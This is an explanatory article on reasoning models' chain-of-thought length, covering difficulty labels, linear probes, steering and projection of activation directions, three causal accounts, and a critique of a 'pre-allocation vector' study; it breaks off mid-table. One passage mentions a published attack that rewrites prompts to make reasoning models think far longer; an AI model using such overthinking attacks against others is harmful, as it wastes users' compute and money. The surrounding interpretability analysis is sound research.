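# Steering difficulty and thinking effort inside reasoning models

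## Thinking length, difficulty and directions inside a language model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of thought, often a long one, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Developers train these models to mark the start and end of the chain with special tokens, and the answer follows the closing token. Reasoning models usually write longer chains for harder problems. Since 2025, several research groups have shown that they can lengthen or shorten the chain while keeping the question the same, by changing numbers inside the network while it runs or by editing a small part of its weights. Some of these changes act on a quantity that tracks how hard the problem is. This raises the question of whether an internal estimate of difficulty determines how long the model thinks or is only correlated with whatever does.

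### Between the two thinking tokens

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit goes up by 1, its odds relative to any other token are multiplied by about 2.7. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

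A reasoning model closes its chain of thought with an end-of-thinking token, which has a logit like any other token. The length of the chain doesn't have to be fixed in advance, because at every position there is some chance that this token comes next. If that chance were the same everywhere, which is unrealistic, a chance of 1 in 1,000 would give chains of about 1,000 tokens on average, and 1 in 2,000 would give about 2,000. Lowering the token's logit by 0.7 at every step would roughly halve this chance and so double the average length. Experimenters can also insert the token themselves. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) set a maximum length and appended the token once the chain passed it, which forces the model to answer with whatever it has so far.

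The chain of thought consists partly of ordinary step-by-step deduction. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and more of those sentences expressed uncertainty, tried out examples or switched to a different approach. The reasoning models were R1 distillations, smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek built from Qwen and Llama models to reason like R1. Much of the work on thinking length uses the same models because anyone can download them and examine their internals.

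Thinking length is the number of tokens between those that open and close a model's thinking. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) use this count in *ThinkEdit*, as do Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, where it is called "reasoning strength". *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the whole output, including the answer, because users pay for all of it, so its counts aren't interchangeable with thinking lengths. A plot in *Think Fast* (2026) shows that counts for OpenAI's o3-mini come in multiples of 64, so small differences can't be measured on that model. Sun and colleagues made the model finish at 8,192 tokens on easier problems and 16,384 on harder ones, so any chain that would have run longer is averaged in at the cap.

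### Longer chains for harder problems, up to a point

Thinking length often rises with difficulty. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several kinds of thinking, gives each item a fitted difficulty score. Total tokens per item, including the prompt and averaged over many models and settings, grow roughly exponentially with that score. The pattern can also be fine-grained. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compares the token counts of two open OpenAI models with human response times on arithmetic. Having to carry a digit reliably slowed people down when the sum was in numerals, but not when it was in words. The larger model reproduced this difference more faithfully than the smaller one, and it used more tokens on numeral sums that required a carry at low, medium and high effort.

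Thinking length does not keep rising with difficulty indefinitely. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested five reasoning models on puzzles of increasing complexity. Their thinking tokens rose at first, then fell past the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly far below their length limits. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports a similar drop for some 2026 models on hard mathematics. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 101,700 output tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 31,300 to 19,900. Kimi K2.6, however, averaged slightly more at the hardest level than at the easiest.

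*Performative Thinking?* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about the link between thinking length and difficulty. Its experiments use a reasoning procedure that can be checked step by step and problems whose complexity can be set exactly. Chain length rose with complexity on familiar kinds of problem but had no relation to it on structurally different ones. On this evidence, the link may depend a good deal on approximate recall of the training data.

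Length also depends heavily on the model. Du and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 used about 28,600 tokens per problem and Opus 4.7 about 7,500, with accuracies of 84.5% and 83.0%. We therefore learn little about a problem by comparing chain lengths across models, and it makes more sense to compare the same model before and after an intervention.

### Three meanings of difficulty

An experiment on difficulty needs labels, and there are three common sources for them.

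The first measure of difficulty is the level that a dataset's makers assign. The usual dataset is MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) rates the problems in each subject from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), following the ratings of the website Art of Problem Solving. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while problems from the AIME, a much harder contest, are level 5. Because the levels are relative to each subject, a level 5 prealgebra problem may not be as hard as a level 5 precalculus problem. The step from 1 to 2 may also differ in size from the step from 4 to 5.

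Human success rates give a finer measure of difficulty. The organisers of American mathematics contests publish the percentage of students who solved each problem, and *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) turns such records into a continuous score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each person has an ability θ, each problem has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)). A person solves the problem half the time when θ equals b, about 88% of the time when θ is two points higher, and about 12% of the time when it is two points lower. Unlike a raw percentage, the score accounts for who took the test, so a problem that 40% of strong contestants solve is rated harder than one that 40% of beginners solve.

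The remaining source of difficulty labels is how often models fail. If a model attempts a problem 20 times and gets it wrong 15 times, the problem's difficulty for that model is 0.75. Researchers can also combine results from many models. For some of their datasets, Ding and colleagues fit the same kind of score to the right and wrong answers of thousands of language models. These labels may not agree with human ones, since a problem that baffles students may be routine for a model trained on many similar ones. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) look for human-derived and model-derived difficulty separately inside a network. A model's own failure rate can also mislead in studies of thinking length. If the model stops too soon on a problem and gets it wrong, the problem will be labeled harder, even though the short thinking may have caused the failure.

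### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

While a model runs, the network keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for every token in the text. These numbers are the activations. The network consists of dozens of layers, one after another, and each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running total at each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer's step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

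h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a block that processes each token's vector separately. Attention moves information from one token to another through several heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far, gathers information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can work out what a single head contributed and change that head while leaving the rest alone.

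After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into the logits for the next token, so a change to the residual stream in a middle layer can affect the logit of the end-of-thinking token. The token position where the change is made also matters. Sheng and colleagues take their measurements at the opening thinking token, when the network has processed the whole question but has not yet written any of the chain of thought.

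### Four operations on activations

A direction is a vector in the residual stream along which activations vary with some property, such as the difficulty of the question. The idea that simple properties often correspond to directions is a working hypothesis. Barez and colleagues find good support for it for some concepts, but substantial evidence against it as a claim about all concepts.

Four operations come up often, and we can show them with a toy network whose residual stream holds only two numbers. Suppose two easy questions give the activations (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two hard questions give (3, 5) and (5, 5).

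A **probe** is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a property off the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. If the easy questions have the label 1 and the hard ones the label 5, the best linear probe here has weights 0 and 1 and no constant. Its output is the second number, which is the correct label for all four questions. Real probes have thousands of weights and could fit almost anything, so researchers need to test them on questions outside the training data. Sheng and colleagues set aside a tenth of their questions for testing and penalise large weights. Lugoloobi and Russell train on four fifths of 500 questions and test on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been tested. They report how well the predicted ranking matches the true one.

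**A difference in means** is the average activation of one group minus the average of another, and it needs no training. Using hard and easy questions as the two groups gives a difficulty direction. For example, if the hard average is (4, 5) and the easy average is (1, 1), the direction is v = (3, 4). Long and short chains of thought give a length direction, and contrasting ways of thinking, such as verbose and concise, give an effort direction.

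The probe and the difference in means, v, are computed from the same four activations but point in different directions. For a new activation h = (7, 1), the probe outputs 1, the label for easy, but along v, h lies nearer to the hard average than to the easy one. Two studies can therefore both claim to have found the difficulty direction and still steer the network in different ways.

**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h while the model runs, so h becomes h + s·v, where s is the steering strength. If v = (3, 4), the activation (7, 1) becomes (8.5, 3) with s = 0.5 and (5.5, −1) with s = −0.5. The question stays the same. If v is a difficulty direction, a positive strength moves the activation towards those of hard questions, and the experimenter counts how many tokens the model thinks for and checks whether its answer is right.

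**Projecting out** removes the part of h that lies along v by replacing h with h − (h·v / v·v) v. For h = (7, 1) and v = (3, 4), h·v is 7×3 + 1×4 = 25 and v·v is 9 + 16 = 25, so the formula subtracts v once and leaves (4, −3). This has no component along v, since 4×3 − 3×4 = 0. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, whereas projecting out removes more from activations with a larger component along v. Researchers can also project v out of the weights through which an attention head writes into the residual stream, so that the head can't write along v for any input.

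### Why a good probe is not enough

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a small network takes three numbers, i, j and k, computes the internal values i + j, i + j + k, and k, and outputs the second. With the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, but replacing that 5 with 100 leaves the output at 9 because the output doesn't depend on the first value.

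In a real network, a probe can also succeed by finding information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses for interventions to test. The probe may read leftover information that no later layer reads, or it may have found a stand-in for difficulty. Hard questions might be longer than easy ones, or come from other topics, and a probe with thousands of weights will pick up on these differences if they help. One check that Barez and colleagues describe is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, its success on the real labels means little.

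Steering and projecting out go further because they change the activation and measure the effect. However, adding a vector can change several properties at once, so a change in thinking length shows that the vector affects length, but not that it does so through difficulty. And if thinking length stays the same after projecting out a direction, the network may still have been using that information from a second copy that the experimenter did not remove.

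## Three accounts of how difficulty and thinking length are linked

Harder questions usually get longer chains of thought, and researchers can predict both difficulty and thinking length from a model's activations. At least three mechanisms inside the model would produce this pattern. They differ in what should happen when an experimenter changes the activations, but some of the most common experiments give the same result under all three.

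### The three accounts

In account A, the model's estimate of a question's difficulty determines how long it thinks. The model forms this estimate while processing the question, and later layers turn it into a length signal, a number in the residual stream that makes the end-of-thinking token more or less likely. If an experimenter raises the difficulty estimate without changing the question, the length signal should rise too, and the model should think for longer.

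In account B, difficulty and length have a common cause. Features of the question, such as the number of conditions or unfamiliar notation, feed both a difficulty estimate and a separate length signal. Only the length signal affects how long the model thinks, so changing the difficulty estimate alone would not change thinking length. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this problem, in which an activation may predict a behaviour because an earlier layer encodes something else that influences both.

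In account C, the chance of an end-of-thinking token depends on what the chain contains so far, not on a planned length. It is low in the middle of a calculation and higher once the chain contains an answer that has passed a check. Hard problems take more steps to reach that point, so the model thinks for longer. The activations may still contain an estimate of difficulty, but it doesn't affect when the model stops.

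Account C could be right even though probes can predict thinking length before the chain begins, because a probe can learn which kinds of question take long to finish. Similarly, a neighbour can predict from the size of a lawn how long it will take to mow, even if the person mowing has no schedule and just stops when the grass is short.

### Length varies between attempts at the same question

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how well we can predict an answer's length from the question. They used ordinary language models, which have no separate thinking phase, so their counts cover the whole answer. On grade-school maths problems, answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged about 230 tokens. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt missed the true length by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median.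 A regression on only the question's length and words missed by 51, so it achieved about half of the probe's improvement without using the model's activations.

Merzouk and colleagues also generated ten answers to each question. On average, an answer's length differed by 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. The activations at the end of the prompt are identical in all ten runs, so a plan stored there can't explain these differences. They must arise while the model is writing, as randomly sampled tokens lead to different texts. Accounts A and B can therefore explain at most the typical length for a question, and something like account C has to explain the rest.

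*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions need more thinking than easier ones, but that shorter attempts at the same question do better than longer ones. This would make sense if the extra length often came from detours.

A result in *Performative Thinking?* counts against the simplest form of account C. Models that had learned to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A*, a search algorithm, wrote chains whose length did not match the work required on unfamiliar problems. If length only reflected that work, the two should have matched. This doesn't rule out account C, because a model that makes mistakes may stop early as a result. The finding is also a problem for account A, because a model that estimated difficulty well should have written longer chains for the mazes that need more steps.

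The accounts can also be combined, since the model might start with a rough length signal and revise it as the work goes well or badly. Merzouk and colleagues compared a probe that reads the current activations with a countdown from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. The probe was more accurate by over a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the activations gain information about the remaining length during writing. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's estimate rose by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", where a model often takes back what it has just written. The model may be updating its length signal there, or the probe may only have learned that long text tends to follow "Wait".

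### A toy case

Suppose the activation at the last question token holds two numbers, a difficulty coordinate d and a length coordinate l, and write it as (d, l). Let the thinking length be

tokens = 1000 + 500 × l

The difficulty coordinate d isn't in the formula, so it has no effect on thinking length. But in ordinary questions, l equals d. If easy questions have the activation (1, 1) and hard ones (3, 3), the model thinks for 1,500 tokens on easy questions and 2,500 on hard ones. This is an example of account B.

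An experimenter who doesn't know the formula builds a direction from difficulty labels alone, subtracting the average activation for easy questions from the average for hard ones, and gets (2, 2). Adding half of this vector to any question's activation raises l by 1 and adds 500 tokens, and subtracting half removes 500. These results don't show that difficulty controls length, because the whole effect comes from l. Adding (0, 1) would also add 500 tokens, while adding (1, 0), which changes only d, would add none.

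This becomes a case of account A if one layer computes l by copying d. An easy question then has the activation (1, 0) before that layer and (1, 1) after it. Adding (1, 0) before the layer gives (2, 0), which the layer turns into (2, 2), so the model thinks for 2,000 tokens instead of 1,500. Adding (1, 0) after the layer gives (2, 1), and the length stays at 1,500. Under account A, then, the vector changes the thinking length only if it is added before the model computes l. Under account B, it doesn't change the length at any layer, because l comes from the features of the question.

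Steering at many layers at once hides this difference. Under account A, the difference in means is (2, 0) before the length layer and (2, 2) after it. If we add half of each at its own layer, an easy question goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), then to (2, 2) and finally to (3, 3). The model thinks for 1,000 extra tokens, and we can't tell from the total that half of them came from difficulty and half from adding to l directly.

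Account C needs a different formula, tokens = 1000 + 500 × n, where n is the number of steps the problem takes. Since n isn't a coordinate of the activation, adding a vector before thinking starts doesn't change n unless it changes how the model approaches the problem. But adding a vector at every position during thinking can lengthen the chain by lowering the logit of the end-of-thinking token each time. Sheng and colleagues add their pre-allocation vector at every layer and token position, so all three accounts are consistent with a change in length in their experiments.

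### When difficulty and length are one direction

In a limiting case, the network represents only one number, x, and tokens = 1000 + 500 × x. A difficulty probe and a length probe would both read x. Difficulty and length would be two names for the same quantity, so there would be no separate difficulty direction, (1, 0), to add, and asking whether steering acts through difficulty or length would make no sense.

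To detect this, we need easy questions that take many tokens, such as adding up sixty numbers, and hard questions that take few, such as some riddles that depend on one insight. If the network has separate directions for difficulty and length, the long sum should have a low d and a high l, and such a riddle should have a high d and a low l. If it has only one direction, both probes will give the long sum the same reading, which must be wrong about either its difficulty or its length.

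### Tests that separate the accounts

The table lists what each account predicts. "Same" means thinking length doesn't change, and "the gap" is the difference in thinking length between hard and easy questions.

| Intervention | A: difficulty sets length | B: common cause | C: no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the hard-minus-easy vector at the last question token only | longer | longer | same |
| Add difficulty without length, before the layer that computes length | longer | same | same |
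| Add difficulty without length, after that layer | same | same | same |
| Add length without difficulty, at the last question token only | longer | longer | same |
| Add difficulty early, then reset the length signal to its old value | returns to normal | same | any change remains |
| Remove difficulty before the layer that computes length | gap closes | gap stays | gap stays |
| Remove the length signal | gap closes | gap closes | gap stays |

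Steering only at the last question token tests whether the thinking length is planned in advance. Under accounts A and B, the length signal is already present at that token. Under account C, nothing there determines when the model stops. If steering doesn't change the length, that is only weak evidence against A and B, because the signal may be spread over several question tokens, or the network may recompute it during thinking by attending to the question. A change in length could also be misleading, since the vector might make the model open with a remark that the problem looks tricky, and that remark might lengthen the rest of the chain. Experimenters could check for this by forcing the steered model to start with its original opening words.

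Separating difficulty from length is harder in practice than in the toy case, because experimenters have to estimate the length axis. If the axis is known to be (0, 1), projecting it out of the difficulty direction (2, 2) leaves (2, 0), which is pure difficulty, and projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), which is pure length. But if experimenters estimate the length axis by comparing long and short chains of thought on ordinary questions, they get (2, 2) again. Projecting this out of the difficulty direction leaves (0, 0), so there is nothing to steer with.

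Questions that are easy but long, or hard but short, solve this problem. Short easy questions have the activation (1, 1), long sums (1, 3) and short riddles (3, 1). Long sums minus short easy questions gives (0, 2), which isolates length, and short riddles minus short easy questions gives (2, 0), which isolates difficulty. Matching the questions on length also helps at early layers, where the length signal doesn't exist yet. There, the ordinary difference in means contains the features that later produce the length signal, so adding it would lengthen the chain even under account B. In questions of equal length, these features should cancel out on average. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) uses a statistical method instead, fitting a probe to the parts of the activations and difficulty labels that length doesn't predict. Steering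 along the resulting direction barely changed thinking length.

Holding the length signal fixed shows whether difficulty affects thinking length through that signal. This can be done with activation patching, which copies an activation recorded in one run into another. Suppose that, under account A, an easy question gives l = 1 in a normal run and the model thinks for 1,500 tokens. In a second run, we add (1, 0) before the length layer, which raises l to 2 and the length to 2,000. In a third run, we add the same vector but overwrite l with the recorded value of 1. If the length returns to 1,500, the whole effect of difficulty passed through the length signal. If it stays at 2,000, difficulty affects length in some other way, perhaps by making the model check its work more often, which fits account C. If it falls to 1,700, then 300 of the 500 extra tokens passed through the length signal and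 200 did not. Patching can therefore measure what share of the effect passes through the length signal, which is useful if the accounts are each partly right.

Removing a direction tests whether length still tracks difficulty without it. Under account A, projecting out d before the length layer sets l to 0 for every question, so easy and hard questions both get 1,000 tokens. Under account B, they keep their 1,500 and 2,500 tokens. The gap between hard and easy questions matters as well as the average. If removing some direction cuts easy questions from 1,500 to 1,000 tokens and hard ones from 2,500 to 2,000, the average falls by 500 but the gap is still 1,000, so this direction affects length without carrying the influence of difficulty. Removing d after the length layer changes nothing under account A, so the result would look like account B. Setting d to its average value of 2, instead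 of 0, keeps the activations closer to normal. Under account A, every question would then get 2,000 tokens.

### Sufficiency and necessity

These tests involve two kinds of causal claim. Barez and colleagues call a component sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. Steering supports a weaker form of sufficiency, that adding a direction to an otherwise normal run changes the behaviour. A stricter test would give an easy question the length signal of a hard one and check whether the model thinks for the full 2,500 tokens.

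A direction can be sufficient to change length without being necessary. Add a third coordinate m to the toy case, so that tokens = 1000 + 500 × l + 500 × m, where m is 0 for every ordinary question. Adding 1 to m lengthens every chain by 500 tokens, but removing m changes nothing because it is already 0. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a successful patch can work through such dormant parts of a network, and so may not reveal how the unmodified model computes its output. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of this effect as one of the assumptions behind activation patching. In the toy case, a difference in means can't point along m, because m is 0 in both groups, but a vector optimised to produce long chains could.

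A second copy of the length signal can also hide the fact that the signal is necessary. If the network uses the larger of two copies and both equal 3 for a hard question, the model still thinks for 2,500 tokens after experimenters remove one. They would have to remove both to see the gap close.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. In the work on thinking length, Sheng and colleagues conclude from steering that the pre-allocation vector is responsible for planning how long the model thinks. Merzouk and colleagues also changed length by steering, but they avoid the word "plan" because steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. They say that showing this would take patching, or removing the natural activity along the direction. They also didn't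 steer with random directions for comparison, so other vectors of the same size might have had a similar effect.

Adding a direction that a probe can read may not be enough to change the behavior the probe detects. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studied how much models rely on their written reasoning, which increases with task difficulty. Probes could detect the degree of reliance, but adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't reliably change it.

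Claims of necessity and sufficiency hold only for the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes removing a direction as evidence of necessity on a particular distribution of inputs, and steering with it as evidence of sufficiency in a particular context. A direction might fully account for the link between difficulty and thinking length on contest mathematics but play no part when the same model writes code.

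## Adding a vector taken from hard and easy questions

Sheng and colleagues argue that a reasoning model's activations contain a plan for how long it will think, which exists before the model writes the first word of its chain of thought. They call this plan the pre-allocation vector and claim that the model thinks longer when the vector is larger. They posted the work in June 2025 and published it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later that year.

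If they are right, account C is at best incomplete, because something fixed in advance affects when the model stops. But their experiments don't distinguish between accounts A and B, because they build the vector from difficulty labels and treat it as a length signal without separating difficulty from length.

The experiments used four R1 distillations built on Qwen models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each model attempted every test question eight times, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt.

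### Predicting the token count before thinking starts

The first experiment tested whether a probe can predict thinking length from the question alone. For each problem in MATH, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the opening thinking token, then let the model think and counted the thinking tokens. Every prompt has the same token at that position, so any difference between two activations must come from the question before it.

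They trained a separate linear probe for each layer using Lasso regression, choosing the weights and constant that minimize the squared prediction errors plus 10 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This sets many of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the thousands of numbers in the activation.

In the paper's main example, the predicted and actual token counts had a correlation of 0.84 on held-out problems, so the probe accounts for about 71% of the variance in thinking length. The correlation exceeded 0.8 for models of every size and was higher in later layers.

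That is a strong result, but it could arise without the model planning how long to think. Suppose the five levels of MATH were equally common, with average thinking lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens within each level. A probe that detected only the level and always predicted that level's average would reach a correlation of 0.82. The real averages are different, but the example shows that a correlation above 0.8 across all of MATH could come largely from telling easy problems from hard ones. Measuring the correlation within a single level would show how well the probe predicts length beyond what the level explains.

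*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) ran this kind of check on a related question, whether a probe can tell early in the chain of thought if an attempt will succeed. The study scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across all problems, the probe reached 0.849, matching an earlier published result of 0.84. The study then tested the same probe within problems, using 256 attempts at each of 22 problems, and concluded that most of the signal came from differences between problems. On a public set of answers from DeepSeek's R1, a score based only on how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded reached 0.873. This evidence concerns correctness, not length, but Sheng and colleagues read their activations before the chain begins, so their probe's input can only contain information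 about the problem.

They also tested the probe outside mathematics, on 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for chatbots. They rewrote each question with a published attack that makes reasoning models think for much longer while leaving accuracy about the same. The probe predicted longer chains for the rewritten questions, so its signal is not confined to contest problems. However, the probe could be responding to the unusual text the attack produces rather than to any planning by the model.

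### Four nearly parallel vectors

To build the pre-allocation vector, Sheng and colleagues took the mean activation at the opening thinking token for each MATH level and subtracted the level 1 mean from the means for levels 2 to 5, which gave four vectors per layer. They compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarities were about 0.99 in the layer where the vectors agreed best, and the average stayed above 0.9 in the other layers. The vectors also got longer as the level rose, roughly in proportion to how many more thinking tokens the models used than on level 1 problems. The researchers conclude that the models use one shared direction, and that position along it encodes the amount of thinking.

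The similarities are high partly because the method subtracts the same level 1 average to get all four vectors. If level 1 problems differ from all the others in some way, such as being much shorter, that difference appears in every vector and makes the vectors more alike. Suppose each average had only two numbers, with level 1 at (0, 0), level 2 at (10, 1) and level 5 at (10, −1). The level 2 and level 5 vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the step from level 2 to level 5 would be (0, −2), almost at right angles to both.

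The growth in length weakens this objection. If two vectors have a similarity of 0.99 and one is twice as long as the other, the step between them has a similarity of 0.96 with the shorter one, so moving up the levels means moving along the shared direction. If the longer vector is only 10% longer, the similarity falls to about 0.5. The lengths grew roughly in line with the extra tokens, so the first case is probably closer, at least for the higher levels. Comparing the steps between neighbouring levels (2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5) would settle the question, because those steps don't share a starting point.

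The researchers also fed the vector to the length probe and got positive token counts in most layers, which they read as further evidence that the vector controls length. But this result follows almost automatically from the earlier ones. The probe is linear and the vector is the difference between two averages, so multiplying the probe's weights by the vector gives the average prediction for hard problems minus the average prediction for easy ones. That difference is positive for any probe that correctly predicts longer chains for harder problems. The formula also adds the probe's constant, which belongs in a prediction for a whole activation but not in the effect of adding a vector, so some of the positive counts may come from the constant.

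The level labels are also a loose measure of how hard problems are for a model. Gjølbye and colleagues fitted difficulty scores to the results of 32 models on 500 MATH problems, and the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the official levels. A vector built from the levels therefore mixes difficulty for the model with whatever else the contest ratings reflect, including question topic and length.

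### Steering towards longer and shorter thinking

For steering, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors into one vector r for each layer. They added it at every layer and every token position, with strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05.

Even at a strength of 0.2, the changes build up, because each layer adds its output to what it receives. The 7-billion-parameter model has 28 layers. If r were the same in all of them and later layers simply passed the changes on, the total change at the last layer would be 28 × 0.2 = 5.6 times r. If r instead grew in proportion to depth, the total would be about 2.9 times the last layer's r. The natural gap between level 1 problems and the harder ones equals r by construction. The layers also react to the changes, so the true total may be larger or smaller, but the steered activations could easily lie outside the range that ordinary questions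 produce.

More negative strengths made the thinking shorter, and accuracy usually fell too. Positive strengths made the thinking longer. The final answer, which follows the end-of-thinking token, hardly changed in length, even though the researchers added the vector there too. This counts against the idea that the vector simply makes the model wordier. However, the answers may be short summaries of a finished solution, which would leave little room for them to grow.

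With a suitable negative strength, the models used far fewer tokens on easy questions while maintaining their accuracy. These were level 1 MATH problems and 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In one example, the problem was to find the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 99 − 100. The unsteered 32-billion-parameter model got −50 by pairing the terms, then solved the problem again by adding the odd and even numbers separately, considered further methods and listed them all, using 2,253 tokens. The steered model paired the terms, multiplied 50 by −1 to get the same answer, and stopped after 113 tokens.

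The two chains also differ in style. The unsteered one opens with a casual remark that it has a problem to solve and rechecks its work several times, while the steered one reads like a textbook solution from its first sentence. The vector therefore did more than make the model stop sooner. A model that starts in a concise style may finish early just because of that style, without any change to a planned length. But on a question about Kant's ethics, the steered QwQ-32B kept its usual conversational opening and still cut its thinking from 1,610 to 418 tokens, so a change of style doesn't explain every case.

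The table gives percent accuracy before and after positive steering on MATH500 (500 problems sampled from MATH), the AIME 2024 contest, and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems).

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.77 → 83.00 | 28.33 → 29.58 | 44.41 → 44.67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.17 → 92.65 | 50.42 → 55.00 | 58.13 → 58.80 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.67 → 94.05 | 61.25 → 67.08 | 62.19 → 63.02 |
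| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.05 → 94.67 | 63.75 → 67.50 | 63.46 → 64.11 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.90 → 96.03 | 65.42 → 66.67 | 31.25 → 31.25 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases and stayed the same in the other. The only gains of more than one percentage point were on AIME 2024, where each score comes from eight attempts at each of 30 problems, or 240 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 121 correct attempts to 132, a gain of 4.58 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model went from 147 to 161, a gain of 5.83 points. Chance could produce gains of this size, because the difference between two unsteered runs of the same model on the same 30 problems has a standard error of up to about 4.6 points.

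The paper gives no rule for choosing the steering strength behind these scores. If the researchers tried all four positive strengths for each model and dataset and reported the best one, a steered run would score highest about four times in five even if steering had no effect on accuracy. That would produce gains in about 12 of the 15 cases. For a model that solves half of the AIME attempts, picking the best of four would add up to 3.3 points on average. The researchers may have chosen the strength in a stricter way, but readers can't rule out that much of the improvement is luck. Choosing the strength on one set of problems and testing it on another would remove this doubt. The effect on token counts is less exposed to this problem because it appears as a gradual trend across the range of strengths.

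QwQ-32B's score on OlympiadBench also looks odd. It is only half the 32-billion-parameter distillation's score, though QwQ-32B is slightly ahead on the other two sets, and it is identical with and without steering. The token cap or a problem with reading the model's answers might explain this, and in either case the score is weak evidence about steering.

### Science questions, code and a Llama model

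The vector comes from contest mathematics, so tests on other material show whether it works as a general control. Sheng and colleagues steered the models on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Two results don't fit the claim that adding the vector gives the model a larger, useful thinking budget.

On GPQA, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote fewer thinking tokens under positive steering. The token cap can't explain this drop, since it only limits how far the average can rise. This model also had the largest AIME gain in the table, so the vector does affect it. Perhaps the direction that separates hard from easy contest problems has a different effect on chemistry or biology questions. Strong steering may also have disrupted the model enough to end some chains of thought early.

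The other case comes from the LiveCodeBench task in which a model predicts a program's output. Steering raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average chain length from 4,682 to 10,482 tokens, as predicted, but its accuracy fell from 8.72% to 0.84%. If the chains that ended normally still averaged 4,682 tokens, about half of the attempts must have run to the 16,384-token cap. Losing half of the attempts at random would have cut accuracy to about 4.4%, so the larger fall suggests that steering also caused errors in attempts that did finish, or that the lost attempts were mostly ones that would have been right. The longer chains here look like a failure to stop, perhaps with the model repeating itself, rather than more work on a harder problem.

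One of the accuracies on GPQA, 5.66%, raises a similar doubt, because guessing among four options gives 25%. A model could score that low by systematically preferring wrong options, but it's more likely that most of the attempts contained no answer that the scoring program could read. If the readable answers were no better than guesses, only about 23% of the attempts contained one (5.66 divided by 25), and if they were better, the share was smaller. An answer may be missing only because the software cut the model off while it was still thinking or because the model put its answer in the wrong format, but accuracy counts these cases the same as wrong answers. It would help to know, for each strength, the share of attempts in which the model finished thinking and gave a readable answer.

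The first version of the paper covered only models built on Qwen and listed this as a limitation. The later version adds an 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation built on Llama, for which the steering strengths are ten times smaller, from −0.02 to 0.02. Token counts are averages.

| Strength | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
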